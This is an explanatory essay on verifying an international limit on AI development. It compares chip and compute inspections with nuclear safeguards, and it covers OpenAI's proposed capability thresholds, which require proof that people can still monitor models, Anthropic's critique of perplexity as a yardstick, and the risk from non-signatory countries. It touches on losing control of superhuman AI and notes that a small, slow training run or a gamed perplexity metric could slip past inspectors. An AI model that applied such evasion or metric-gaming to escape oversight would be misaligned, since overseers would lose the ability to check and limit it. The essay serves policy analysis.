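The comparison covers only the risks of cooperation, so the lower-risk areas may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an AI incident is safe to write, but it wouldn't help determine whether a new model can design a weapon. Bessent's promise to exchange best practices for testing counts as a protocol as long as officials only describe their methods. Testing each other's unreleased models would be the riskier kind of cooperation.

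Some people in China support going further. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the IAEA's work. They also doubted that the United States would honour any agreement.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit AI progress could cap the compute used to train a model, cap what the model can do, or require certain safeguards before training continues. To enforce a cap on compute, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are calculating.

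| Item | Why it is hard to get | What outsiders can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-grade uranium | Needs enrichment plants | Large plants, equipment purchases, traces of material | A small hidden plant |
| Long-range missiles | Need factories and test flights | Silos and tests, from satellites | Mobile launchers |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few factories can make them | Large data centres and their power supply | What the chips are calculating |
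| Trained models | Need a great many chips for weeks or months | Models that companies release | Private models and stolen copies |

Chips are the best counterpart to uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and later check that they were where the owner said. But millions are already in use, and smugglers have years of experience moving them. Inspectors would also have to count the chips China makes itself.

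Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is being used for. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 calculations, which is less than the largest runs use now. If each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about a month. They would need well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. With 10,000 chips, the run would use about as much power as an ordinary data centre, so inspectors might not notice it. But it would take nearly ten months, which is longer than China's present lag behind America.

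A fixed cap on computation gets weaker every year as software improves. If efficiency triples annually, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today will need only about a ninth as many in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI at the same level. The IAEA, by contrast, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it doesn't have to lower that figure every year.

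Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. During this process, most of the chips are producing answers, just as they do for customers. Devices built into the chips could in principle record how owners use the chips without revealing the details, but Bucknall and colleagues describe this technology as at an early stage. The devices would also have to withstand tampering by owners who have the chips in their own buildings and a strong motive to interfere.

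### The companies' proposals for limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might lose control of an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their goals. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

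Altman and Brockman say that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They write that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, even though the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other labs followed similar standards. This is the problem described in the race models, and a shared rule is the usual solution. But they leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

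OpenAI's suggested yardstick, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces (words or parts of words) and the model gave the piece that came next in each position a probability p, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) · Σ ln p)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity also depends on how the developer divides up the text. Two models could give a passage the same probability, but one might split it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,300. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has about 5.9 and looks much better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character on the same text, but a model that had seen the text in training would still have an unfair advantage.

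InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between labs and leave out the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone seems likely to do that, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at doing things without making it better at predicting text. The test ban had a similar effect when it moved nuclear tests underground.

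OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less about whether to have limits. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight on the day of OpenAI's proposal, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The two rivals have therefore moved closer to a common limit than the US government has with China.

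### A country outside the agreement

Neither an agreement among American companies nor an American law would bind a lab in Beijing. If the American labs spent four months at a threshold proving that their safeguards worked, their seven-month lead would shrink to three months. If they stopped there permanently, a Chinese lab could reach the threshold and continue past it, though it would probably need more than seven months because it would have no newer American models to copy.

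The United States could use its control over chips to slow an outsider, but this would make it harder to persuade China to join. China could also offer to accept a limit only after the controls end, which would bring back the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko.

An agreement that leaves out one country may still be worth having. Fallout adds up, so the test ban made the air cleaner even though China and France kept testing. AI risk adds up too, though one outsider could still cause the disaster the others avoided. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 27%. If two of them eliminate their own risk, the total falls to 10%. The benefit disappears if the third developer sees a chance to win and becomes reckless enough to raise its own risk to 27%.

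America and China build nearly all of the most capable models, so if the two agreed on a limit, countries like India and France would have to accept one they hadn't negotiated. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained a right to civilian nuclear technology in return. OpenAI's proposal doesn't offer other countries anything comparable, whereas Xi is already promising them training and open models.
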